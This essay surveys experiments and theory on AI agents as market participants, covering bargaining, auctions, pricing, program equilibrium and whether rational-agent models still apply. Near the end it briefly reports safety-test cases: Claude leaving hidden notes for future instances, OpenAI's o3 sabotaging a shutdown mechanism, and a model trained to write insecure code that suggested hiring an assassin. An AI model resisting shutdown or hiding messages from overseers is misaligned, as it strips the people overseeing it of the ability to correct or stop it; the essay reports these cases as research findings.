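Experiments also show that an agent that wins a larger share of the gains can close fewer deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a bargaining model trained in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate examples, which roughly doubled its share of the gains but reduced the number of deals it closed. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals, but the model lost some of its extra share.

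*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people from many countries wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. According to MIT Sloan, aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but warm and empathetic ones generally did better because their counterparts were more likely to stay and agree. An aggressive approach therefore looks less attractive when the other side can walk away, as it can in most markets.

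### Who wrote the prompt, and which model read it?

Bargaining might become more uniform if everyone used the same few models. For *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had each participant write one prompt for an agent buying a used Toyota and another for an agent selling it. As in the example above, the seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere. Participants could test both prompts as often as they liked, and they earned a bonus that grew with their agents' gains. *Agentic Interactions* compares these negotiations with others in which people bargained directly.

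The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's did. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on Imas's talk of the same title, reports that people most often split the gain equally, while the agents' results were widely spread. Participants' measured traits, such as personality and demographics, explained about 17% of the variation in what their agents earned, even though the agents had no information about these traits. A numerical summary of the prompts' wording explained 63%. The gap between men and women reversed when their agents bargained for them.

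All the participants had the same goal, so these differences can't reflect different wishes. Imas and colleagues attribute some of them to "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's goal effectively. If that ability gets people better results in real markets, agents could create a new form of inequality, even among people with access to the same technology.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) points to a different source of inequality. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings with each other. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, and the agents then bargained without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One agent judged its employee's taste well but got them a snowboard they didn't need, identical to one they already owned.

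In parallel markets without real exchanges, Claude Opus 4.5 represented some employees and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 represented others. For the same item, sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, when the median price was only $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Employees did not notice the difference, rating the deals 4.05 on average with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. This is a problem for the view that loyal, capable agents will win customers, because customers may not be able to tell which agents those are.

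Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers earned about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. Imas and colleagues found almost the reverse of Project Deal's results: prompts mattered a great deal and better models made little difference. However, their participants wrote whole strategies and had practised with them, while Anthropic's mostly told their agents what manner to adopt, such as that of a dejected cowboy. A better model may also change the result only when the other side has a worse one. Both experiments are small, and Anthropic's participants were volunteers from an AI company.

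An advantage in bargaining may matter little in most shops because, as Practical Ecommerce notes, most online purchases have a fixed price. It could matter more in markets where people still haggle, such as those for second-hand goods and freelance work.

### Knowing too much about the other side

To represent a buyer well, an agent may need to know the most the buyer would pay. A seller's agent that learned this number could use it to demand a higher price. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents learn such facts about each other.

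Some of their tests used a double auction with three buyers and three sellers, all running on the same model and each trading at most one unit. Each named one price and could not revise it. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. With coarse information, the agents knew their own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked. With full information, they also knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade they achieved in 30 such markets.

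| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The auction nearly always matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyer often bid less than the seller asked. Suppose a buyer values the good at 100 and the seller's cost is 40. If each knows only their own figure, the buyer might bid 85 and the seller might ask 50, and they trade. If each also knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 50 and the seller might ask 90. Each tries to take most of the gain of 60, so they don't trade and neither gets any of it. With full information, sellers on all ten models in the study asked for more above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten bid further below their values. In the markets with the most to gain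 from each trade, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades.

A rational agent acting alone can't lose from extra information, since it can ignore the information. In a market, other participants also respond to what they learn, so in economic theory extra information can leave an agent worse off. It can also leave the agent better off, because secrecy can prevent trades that would benefit both sides.

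People seem to cope better than language models with full information. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that prices in a laboratory market converged to the competitive level even when traders had complete information. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, which could name only one price. Traders who can see an offer fail and try again may learn not to ask for too much.

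Full information sometimes raised the gains. Erdogan and colleagues also had pairs of agents swap quantities of two goods. When the agents learned each other's exact values as well as which good the other preferred, the gains fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum with GPT-6 Sol and rose from 72% to 86% with Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-6 Sol's agents more often made counteroffers that raised their own gain by less than they reduced the other agent's. With ten goods, beneficial swaps were harder to find, and full information raised the gains for nine of the ten models.

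When a buyer and a seller bargained over one good, full information could produce more deals but less equal ones. With four messages per negotiation, it raised the agreement rate of GPT-5.1's agents from 70% to 93% but lowered the average equality score of their agreements from 0.84 to 0.24. Erdogan and colleagues calculated this score as 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is one side's share of the gain, so an equal split scores 1 and a split of 94 to 6 scores about 0.23. With only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 97% of the gain, close to the theoretical prediction for two rational agents.

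Information about rivals had a different effect in a simulated job market. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) had language model agents bid for work or spend time training to improve their skills. When the market revealed the previous round's winning bids, the agents undercut each other and trained less, so employers paid less but had a less skilled workforce.

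Information can be useful when it goes to a mediator instead of the other agent. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' tests, a mediator proposed the swap that would maximise the total gain, and both agents had to accept it. When the mediator had full information, its proposals led to nearly the best possible results, in the same markets where agents negotiating directly did better with coarse information. But the principals would have to trust whoever ran the mediator with the numbers they most want to hide.

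## Do models of rational agents still apply?

Language model agents sometimes bargain much as theory predicts rational agents would, but sometimes they lose a large part of the possible gains because each side asks for too much. Economists can therefore find evidence both for keeping the rational agent in their models and for replacing it. They disagree about which to do, partly because they want different things from a model.

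### Machina economicus

In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) argued that economic theory might describe machines better than it describes people. AI researchers try to build programs that perceive the world and act to advance specified goals, which is close to how economists define a rational agent. Parkes and Wellman called such a program *machina economicus*.

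They thought the theory would be especially useful for designing rules. Suppose an auction rewards bidders who bid a little less than the item is worth to them, but working out how much less is difficult. The designer could instead ask bidders what the item is worth to them and have the auction calculate each one's best bid. If it does this correctly, nobody gains by lying. Economists call this the revelation principle. In the Harvard SEAS interview, Parkes gave internet advertising as a working example, because advertisers report their budgets and goals and the search engine's algorithms calculate the bids. A well-designed program should be able to identify honesty as the best strategy in such a system, which people often fail to do.

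The argument depends on the quality of the bidding program, because Kolumbus and Nisan showed that advertisers can gain by giving false information to a program that is still learning.

Parkes said in the interview that machines could not be perfectly rational in many complex settings and almost surely never would be, and that machina economicus might therefore need its own economic theories.

### What is the agent optimising?

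Hadfield and Koh agree that developers build AI systems by optimisation, but they don't think economists can simply relabel the people in their models as AI. One reason is that nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimising. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to put security flaws into the code it wrote. The model also suggested that a user who was having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin, which a developer who had tested only its code would have missed.

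Another reason is that interaction can magnify small differences between agents. If two shops selling a console for $200 use pricing programs that undercut each other by a dollar at a time, the price falls to cost, but it stays at $200 if the programs match each other's prices instead. A test of how each type of program responds to a single price would show a difference of only a dollar, which might seem unimportant.

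Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, are more confident in existing theory. They describe AI agents as optimising objectives that their designers choose, and argue that anyone with access to a model's parameters can largely predict and reproduce its decisions. On this view, AI agents face trade-offs and respond to incentives as people do, and economists need to add to their principles rather than replace them. But reproducing a decision is easier than predicting one. A developer can run a model twice on the same prompt and get the same answer without knowing how it would respond to different wording, and many of the preference tests found inconsistencies when the wording changed.

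The Australian Treasury's *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), a lecture on economic theory, takes a middle position. It argues that AI narrows the conditions under which economists can infer people's welfare from their choices, because a chatbot may help form the preferences it then serves. It also predicts a change in contract theory. Employers use incentives because work takes effort and is hard to observe. Software doesn't shirk, so the main problem becomes specifying what it should do.

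An example in the same lecture suggests that incentives still matter during training. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than raising a false alarm, so developers often penalise missed cases more heavily when training a diagnostic program. Autor and colleagues found that this can produce worse decisions than training the program to predict accurately and accounting for the relative harm of the two errors afterwards. The heavier penalty reflects the developer's goal correctly, but it can reduce how much the program gains from learning to tell patients apart, which weakens its incentive to acquire the information it needs.

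### The resting point and the path

Equilibrium describes where a market could come to rest. In *Machina-economicus or homo-complexicus*, Daneke (2020) thinks this is the wrong thing to study. Daneke belongs to complexity economics, a school that treats an economy as a system that seldom stops changing. Its researchers give simulated agents simple rules and let them interact. Daneke quotes Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, who describe running such a system forward to see which large-scale structures emerge. Those structures then change how the agents behave.

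Daneke also rejects rational behaviour as a benchmark, and fears that AI will revive a theory that had been failing. If economists put programs that act like textbook agents into their models, the theory may appear to work because the programs have replaced the people whose behaviour contradicted it. Daneke would rather use AI to study agents with mixed motives who learn from each other, as John Holland and the other builders of the Santa Fe artificial stock market did.

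Part of this criticism applies only to agents who are selfish and fully informed, and a rational agent doesn't have to be either. The objection to equilibrium is stronger. Q-learning sellers like those of Calvano and colleagues could take years to settle in a real market. Firms would probably replace the programs before then, so customers would mostly pay prices set before the programs settled. The prices set by Lee's language models mostly stopped falling far sooner. Whether behavior before equilibrium matters more than the equilibrium itself depends on how fast the agents adjust compared with how often the market changes.

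Studying the path also has drawbacks. A small flaw in a simulation can produce a striking result, as Ehrentreich found in the Santa Fe market. An equilibrium calculation needs fewer details about how agents learn, so it is easier to apply to a market where the programs are secret.

### Does the market remove bad optimisers?

Economists have a well-known reply to the complaint that nobody calculates like a rational agent. Milton Friedman, who popularised this reply in 1953, compared a firm to an expert billiard player. The player doesn't solve equations before a shot, but an observer can predict the shot by assuming they do, because someone who often missed wouldn't be an expert. Similarly, firms that fell far short of the most profitable decisions would run out of money, so the survivors would behave as if they maximised profit, however they made their decisions. The argument is attractive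 when applied to AI agents because nobody can fully explain how a language model chooses a price.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) had already made a more cautious version of the argument. If thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has petrol stations, soon the only people still travelling will be on that road. An economist who knows where the stations are can predict this without assuming that anyone planned their route. By the same reasoning, higher wages should favour firms with fewer workers per machine, even if every owner says that wages don't affect how many people they employ.

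According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists regard *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* as an important revival of their approach, while many mainstream economists read it as a defence of profit maximisation. But its argument doesn't show that surviving firms maximise profit. A firm needs only a positive profit to survive, and has to beat only its actual rivals. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

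Selection also depends on variety. If all the travellers follow the same navigation app down a road without petrol stations, nobody is left to show that another road was better. Firms that buy the same pricing model could likewise all make the same mistake. Alchian expected firms to copy successful rivals, but thought that imperfect copying would produce new ideas by accident. Software can be copied exactly, which removes that source of variety. Firms can still give a shared model different instructions and data, and the negotiations that Imas and colleagues studied suggest that instructions alone can make results vary widely.

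Some mistakes raise profits when every firm makes them. Suppose both shops in one town use a pricing program that fails to find profitable price cuts. They charge $200 and each make a profit of $2,500 a day. In another town, both shops use a program that finds every profitable price cut, so they charge $150 and make no profit. If firms use their profits to expand, the first program will spread, even though it optimises badly.

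A shop with the better program could move to the first town, charge $199 and take all the customers. Competition can therefore remove the mistake when shops using the two programs are in the same market, but may reward it when they are in separate markets. The mistake may persist even in a shared market, because a seller in Asker and colleagues' simplest market never gained by switching to the better-informed program.

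Selection also takes time. Firms usually take years to fail, while vendors may replace a model within months. Survivors may also have just been lucky. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

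The more cautious version of the argument therefore applies to AI agents better than Friedman's does. If the price of using language models rose sharply, for example, an economist could predict that pricing agents that call a model every period would lose ground to those that call it every 25 periods. That prediction doesn't require either kind of agent to set the most profitable price.

### New rules and new models

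Suppose an online shoe shop charges $20 for each return, and customers send back 2% of the shoes they buy. The shop makes returns free and expects the rate to stay at 2%. Instead, many customers order three sizes and return two. The fee had kept returns low, so the old rate was a poor guide to what would happen without it.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism, now known as the Lucas critique, of the models that governments used to plan economic policy. Those models relied on past statistical relationships, but people had formed their habits under the old policies and would change them under new ones. The usual remedy is to model what the new policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences, and use that to work out how people will respond. For example, a customer who would pay $15 to avoid waiting for the right size has reason to order extra pairs if returns are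 free, but not if each return costs $20.

AI agents also change their behaviour when the rules change. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) placed groups of six language model agents in simulated worlds for up to 25 days. Agents used energy every day, earned more by solving cybersecurity problems, and could give energy to each other. An agent that ran out was removed. In four worlds, the researchers still tracked energy but let agents carry on after running out. Gifts and other transfers of energy fell to 1, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered.

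Agents in these four worlds made far fewer transfers than those in the main experiment, even though they had more time to make them. They all survived to the end, while agents in the main experiment lasted about 11 days on average. An economist would expect this if energy had lost its value, and it supports Yang and Zhai's view that AI agents respond to incentives. Removing an instruction to survive, while keeping the consequences of running out of energy, barely changed how much agents helped each other. Wording mattered much more in the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, so neither result is a safe guide to agents in general.

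The usual remedy for the Lucas critique works less well when a vendor can replace the agent. If a customer's shopping agent acts as though avoiding a wait is worth $15, an update could change that figure to $5 or $50 while the customer's own preferences stay the same. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2 sellers colluded much less than GPT-4 sellers had. Differences between vendors may matter too. Zhang and Shang had an elected agent assign the work in some worlds and software assign it at random in others. Letting the elected agent assign work raised inequality, measured from 0 to 1, by 0.122 with GPT agents and 0.047 with DeepSeek agents. Each figure compares only three worlds with three others, so the gap between vendors could be partly chance.

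AI models change quickly, and findings about today's models may not hold for the next ones, so Hadfield and Koh look for differences between AI agents and people that don't depend on a particular model. They also point out that economists can run experiments on AI agents cheaply, in large numbers, and with stakes close to those of real markets. An economist could test how next year's shopping agent responds to a new rule before the agent is released, which isn't possible with next year's human shoppers. The test would show the effects of an update, but only in the situations the economist thought to include.

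### Equilibria that are hard to find

Even an agent that wanted to play an equilibrium strategy might be unable to find one. Checking a proposed Nash equilibrium is usually easy, because it only requires testing whether any player would gain by switching strategies. Finding one can be much harder. One method for two-player games is to guess which actions each player sometimes uses, then solve equations for the probabilities of those actions. There are about a trillion possible guesses if each player has 20 actions, and about a trillion trillion if each has 40.

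In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou published a proof that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then showed that this is true even with two players. Computer scientists had tried for decades to solve some of the problems in this class quickly, without success. Clever methods often find an equilibrium quickly, but no method can do so in every game unless all the problems in PPAD can be solved quickly too. If markets are games whose equilibria no computer can find in a reasonable time, the argument goes, economists shouldn't expect the people or programs in them to reach one.

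This argument still applies to more capable AI, because the theorem covers every possible algorithm, including any that a language model might invent. But it concerns the hardest games, and it doesn't prove that PPAD problems are hard. Parkes's example of success in the Harvard SEAS interview was a two-player form of poker that researchers had effectively solved. In such a game, one player's loss is the other's gain, which makes an equilibrium far easier to compute. Success at poker is therefore weak evidence about markets, where two sellers can both gain from a high price.

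The argument also explains little of what AI agents did in the experiments of 2025 and 2026. Most of those markets had equilibria that an economist could calculate in moments. Lee's Gemini sellers, for example, set their prices too high and could have found a better price by experimenting a little. Computation is a more convincing obstacle in markets with many linked decisions, such as an auction for hundreds of radio licences where each licence's value depends on which others the buyer wins.

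Economists can also use a weaker solution concept than Nash equilibrium, such as correlated equilibrium, which programs approach when they have low swap regret and a manageable number of actions. The computational argument is therefore a better reason to change the solution concept than to stop predicting where learners will end up.

### Programs that read each other

Economists can also extend the theory to cover things that people can't do. Suppose two shops sell consoles for a single day, and each can charge only $200 or $180. They earn $2,500 each if both charge $200, and $1,500 each if both charge $180. If only one charges $180, it earns $3,000 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each shop does better at $180 whatever the other does, and neither can threaten to retaliate later because they compete only once, so both charge $180.

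Now suppose each shop must let a program set its price, and each program can read the other's text first. Both shops submit this instruction: "If the other program is identical to this one, charge $200. Otherwise, charge $180." The programs match, so each shop earns $2,500. A shop that submitted anything else would face a rival price of $180 and earn at most $1,500. Neither shop can gain by changing its program, so the two programs form a Nash equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 and called it program equilibrium.

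The rational agents in this theory are the shops that choose the programs. They still maximise profit, and the definition of equilibrium hasn't changed, but their available actions now include a commitment that depends on the rival's commitment. Without programs, a shopkeeper could promise to charge $200 if the other shopkeeper was equally trustworthy, but neither could check what the other intended.

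The arrangement is fragile because it requires the two programs' text to match exactly. A single extra space in one program would bring both prices down to $180, even if the programs behaved the same way. Hadfield and Koh point to later work on programs that predict each other's behaviour instead of comparing text. But a program that simulates its rival may have to simulate the rival simulating it, and so on forever.

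Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution. In this example, a program could charge $200 without simulating its rival 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate its rival and copy the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both always charge $200. A rival that always charges $180 has a 5% chance of earning $3,000 and a 95% chance of earning $1,500. It earns $1,575 on average, well below the $2,500 it would earn by charging $200.

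Program equilibrium does not predict that sellers will cooperate, because two programs that always charge $180 also form an equilibrium. To cooperate this way, firms would need to prove that the program they disclose sets their prices, and most have good reasons to keep it secret. If they did cooperate, customers would pay more, and the usual competitive price would no longer be the only one that rational sellers could settle on in a single encounter.

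### Editable memory and preferences

A rational person acting alone can't gain by forgetting something useful, but forgetting can help in a negotiation. A car buyer can gain by sending an agent with a strict price limit, because the seller can't persuade the agent to exceed it. An AI agent can get the same advantage by deleting its permission to pay more, if the seller can verify the deletion. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may choose what to remember for reasons like this, or leave messages for their later selves. They cite a safety test in which Claude, expecting to lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances.

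Forgetting creates problems for the theory of rational choice itself. In a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits to get home, which is worth 4. Taking the first exit is worth 0, and missing both is worth 1. The driver can't remember whether they have already passed an exit. If the driver can't choose at random, the best plan is to keep going and get 1, because a driver who plans to turn off will do so at the first exit. But on reaching an exit, the driver may reason that it has a 50% chance of being the second, so turning off is worth 2 on average. A driver who acts on this reasoning turns off at the first exit and gets 0.

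The driver has learned nothing unexpected, yet the best action seems to have changed. Economists disagree about which calculation is right. An AI agent that restarts with an empty memory is in the driver's position whenever two stages of its task look the same. If the agent can choose at random, the best plan made in advance is to keep going at each exit with probability two thirds, which gives an average payoff of 1.33.

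Preferences could also change during a game. An agent that wants a good price might make itself hate conceding, because it would then bargain better. Hadfield and Koh think economists can extend their tools to cover this by treating the next period's preferences as something an agent chooses. But such changes would make behaviour harder to interpret. An agent that changed its preferences between Monday and Tuesday could choose what it most preferred on each day and still fail Afriat's test of consistency, which assumes that one set of preferences explains all the purchases.

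The people who rely on an agent may want to change its preferences too, and the agent may have reason to stop them. An agent that wants to maximise sales will sell less if somebody reprograms it to care about refunds. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. Models of employers and workers normally leave out this conflict, because an employer can change a worker's pay but can't rewrite what the worker wants.

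### What is the model for?

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could find out how many competing firms use the same model, how much an agent's behaviour changes with each update, and whether firms can verify each other's programs. Daneke's claim that economies are usually out of equilibrium is also empirical, although the answer may differ between the markets for televisions and shares.

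Other disagreements come from using models for different purposes. A competition authority, for example, wants to know whether customers are paying too much. Researchers could call the GPT-4 sellers' prices high because they knew what rational sellers competing once would have charged. That comparison would be just as useful if no seller were rational. Dropping the rational benchmark, as Daneke proposes, would leave the authority needing another standard.

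A firm setting tomorrow's price needs to forecast what its rival's program will do. It will probably learn more by running a similar program than by calculating an equilibrium. For this purpose, complexity economists are right to study the path the market takes, and Hadfield and Koh are right to ask what the program is optimising.

An auction designer needs rules that will still work when bidding programs improve. A rule that a perfectly rational bidder could exploit is risky even if today's programs haven't found the weakness. Parkes and Wellman were mainly concerned with this kind of design, so their case for rational models doesn't depend on every machine being rational already. The designer should also test the rule with programs that are still learning.

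Friedman thought economists should judge a model by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. That standard is reasonable for the firm's forecast. It is less helpful to the competition authority, because its benchmark doesn't predict what sellers will charge, so the benchmark isn't wrong if they charge something else.
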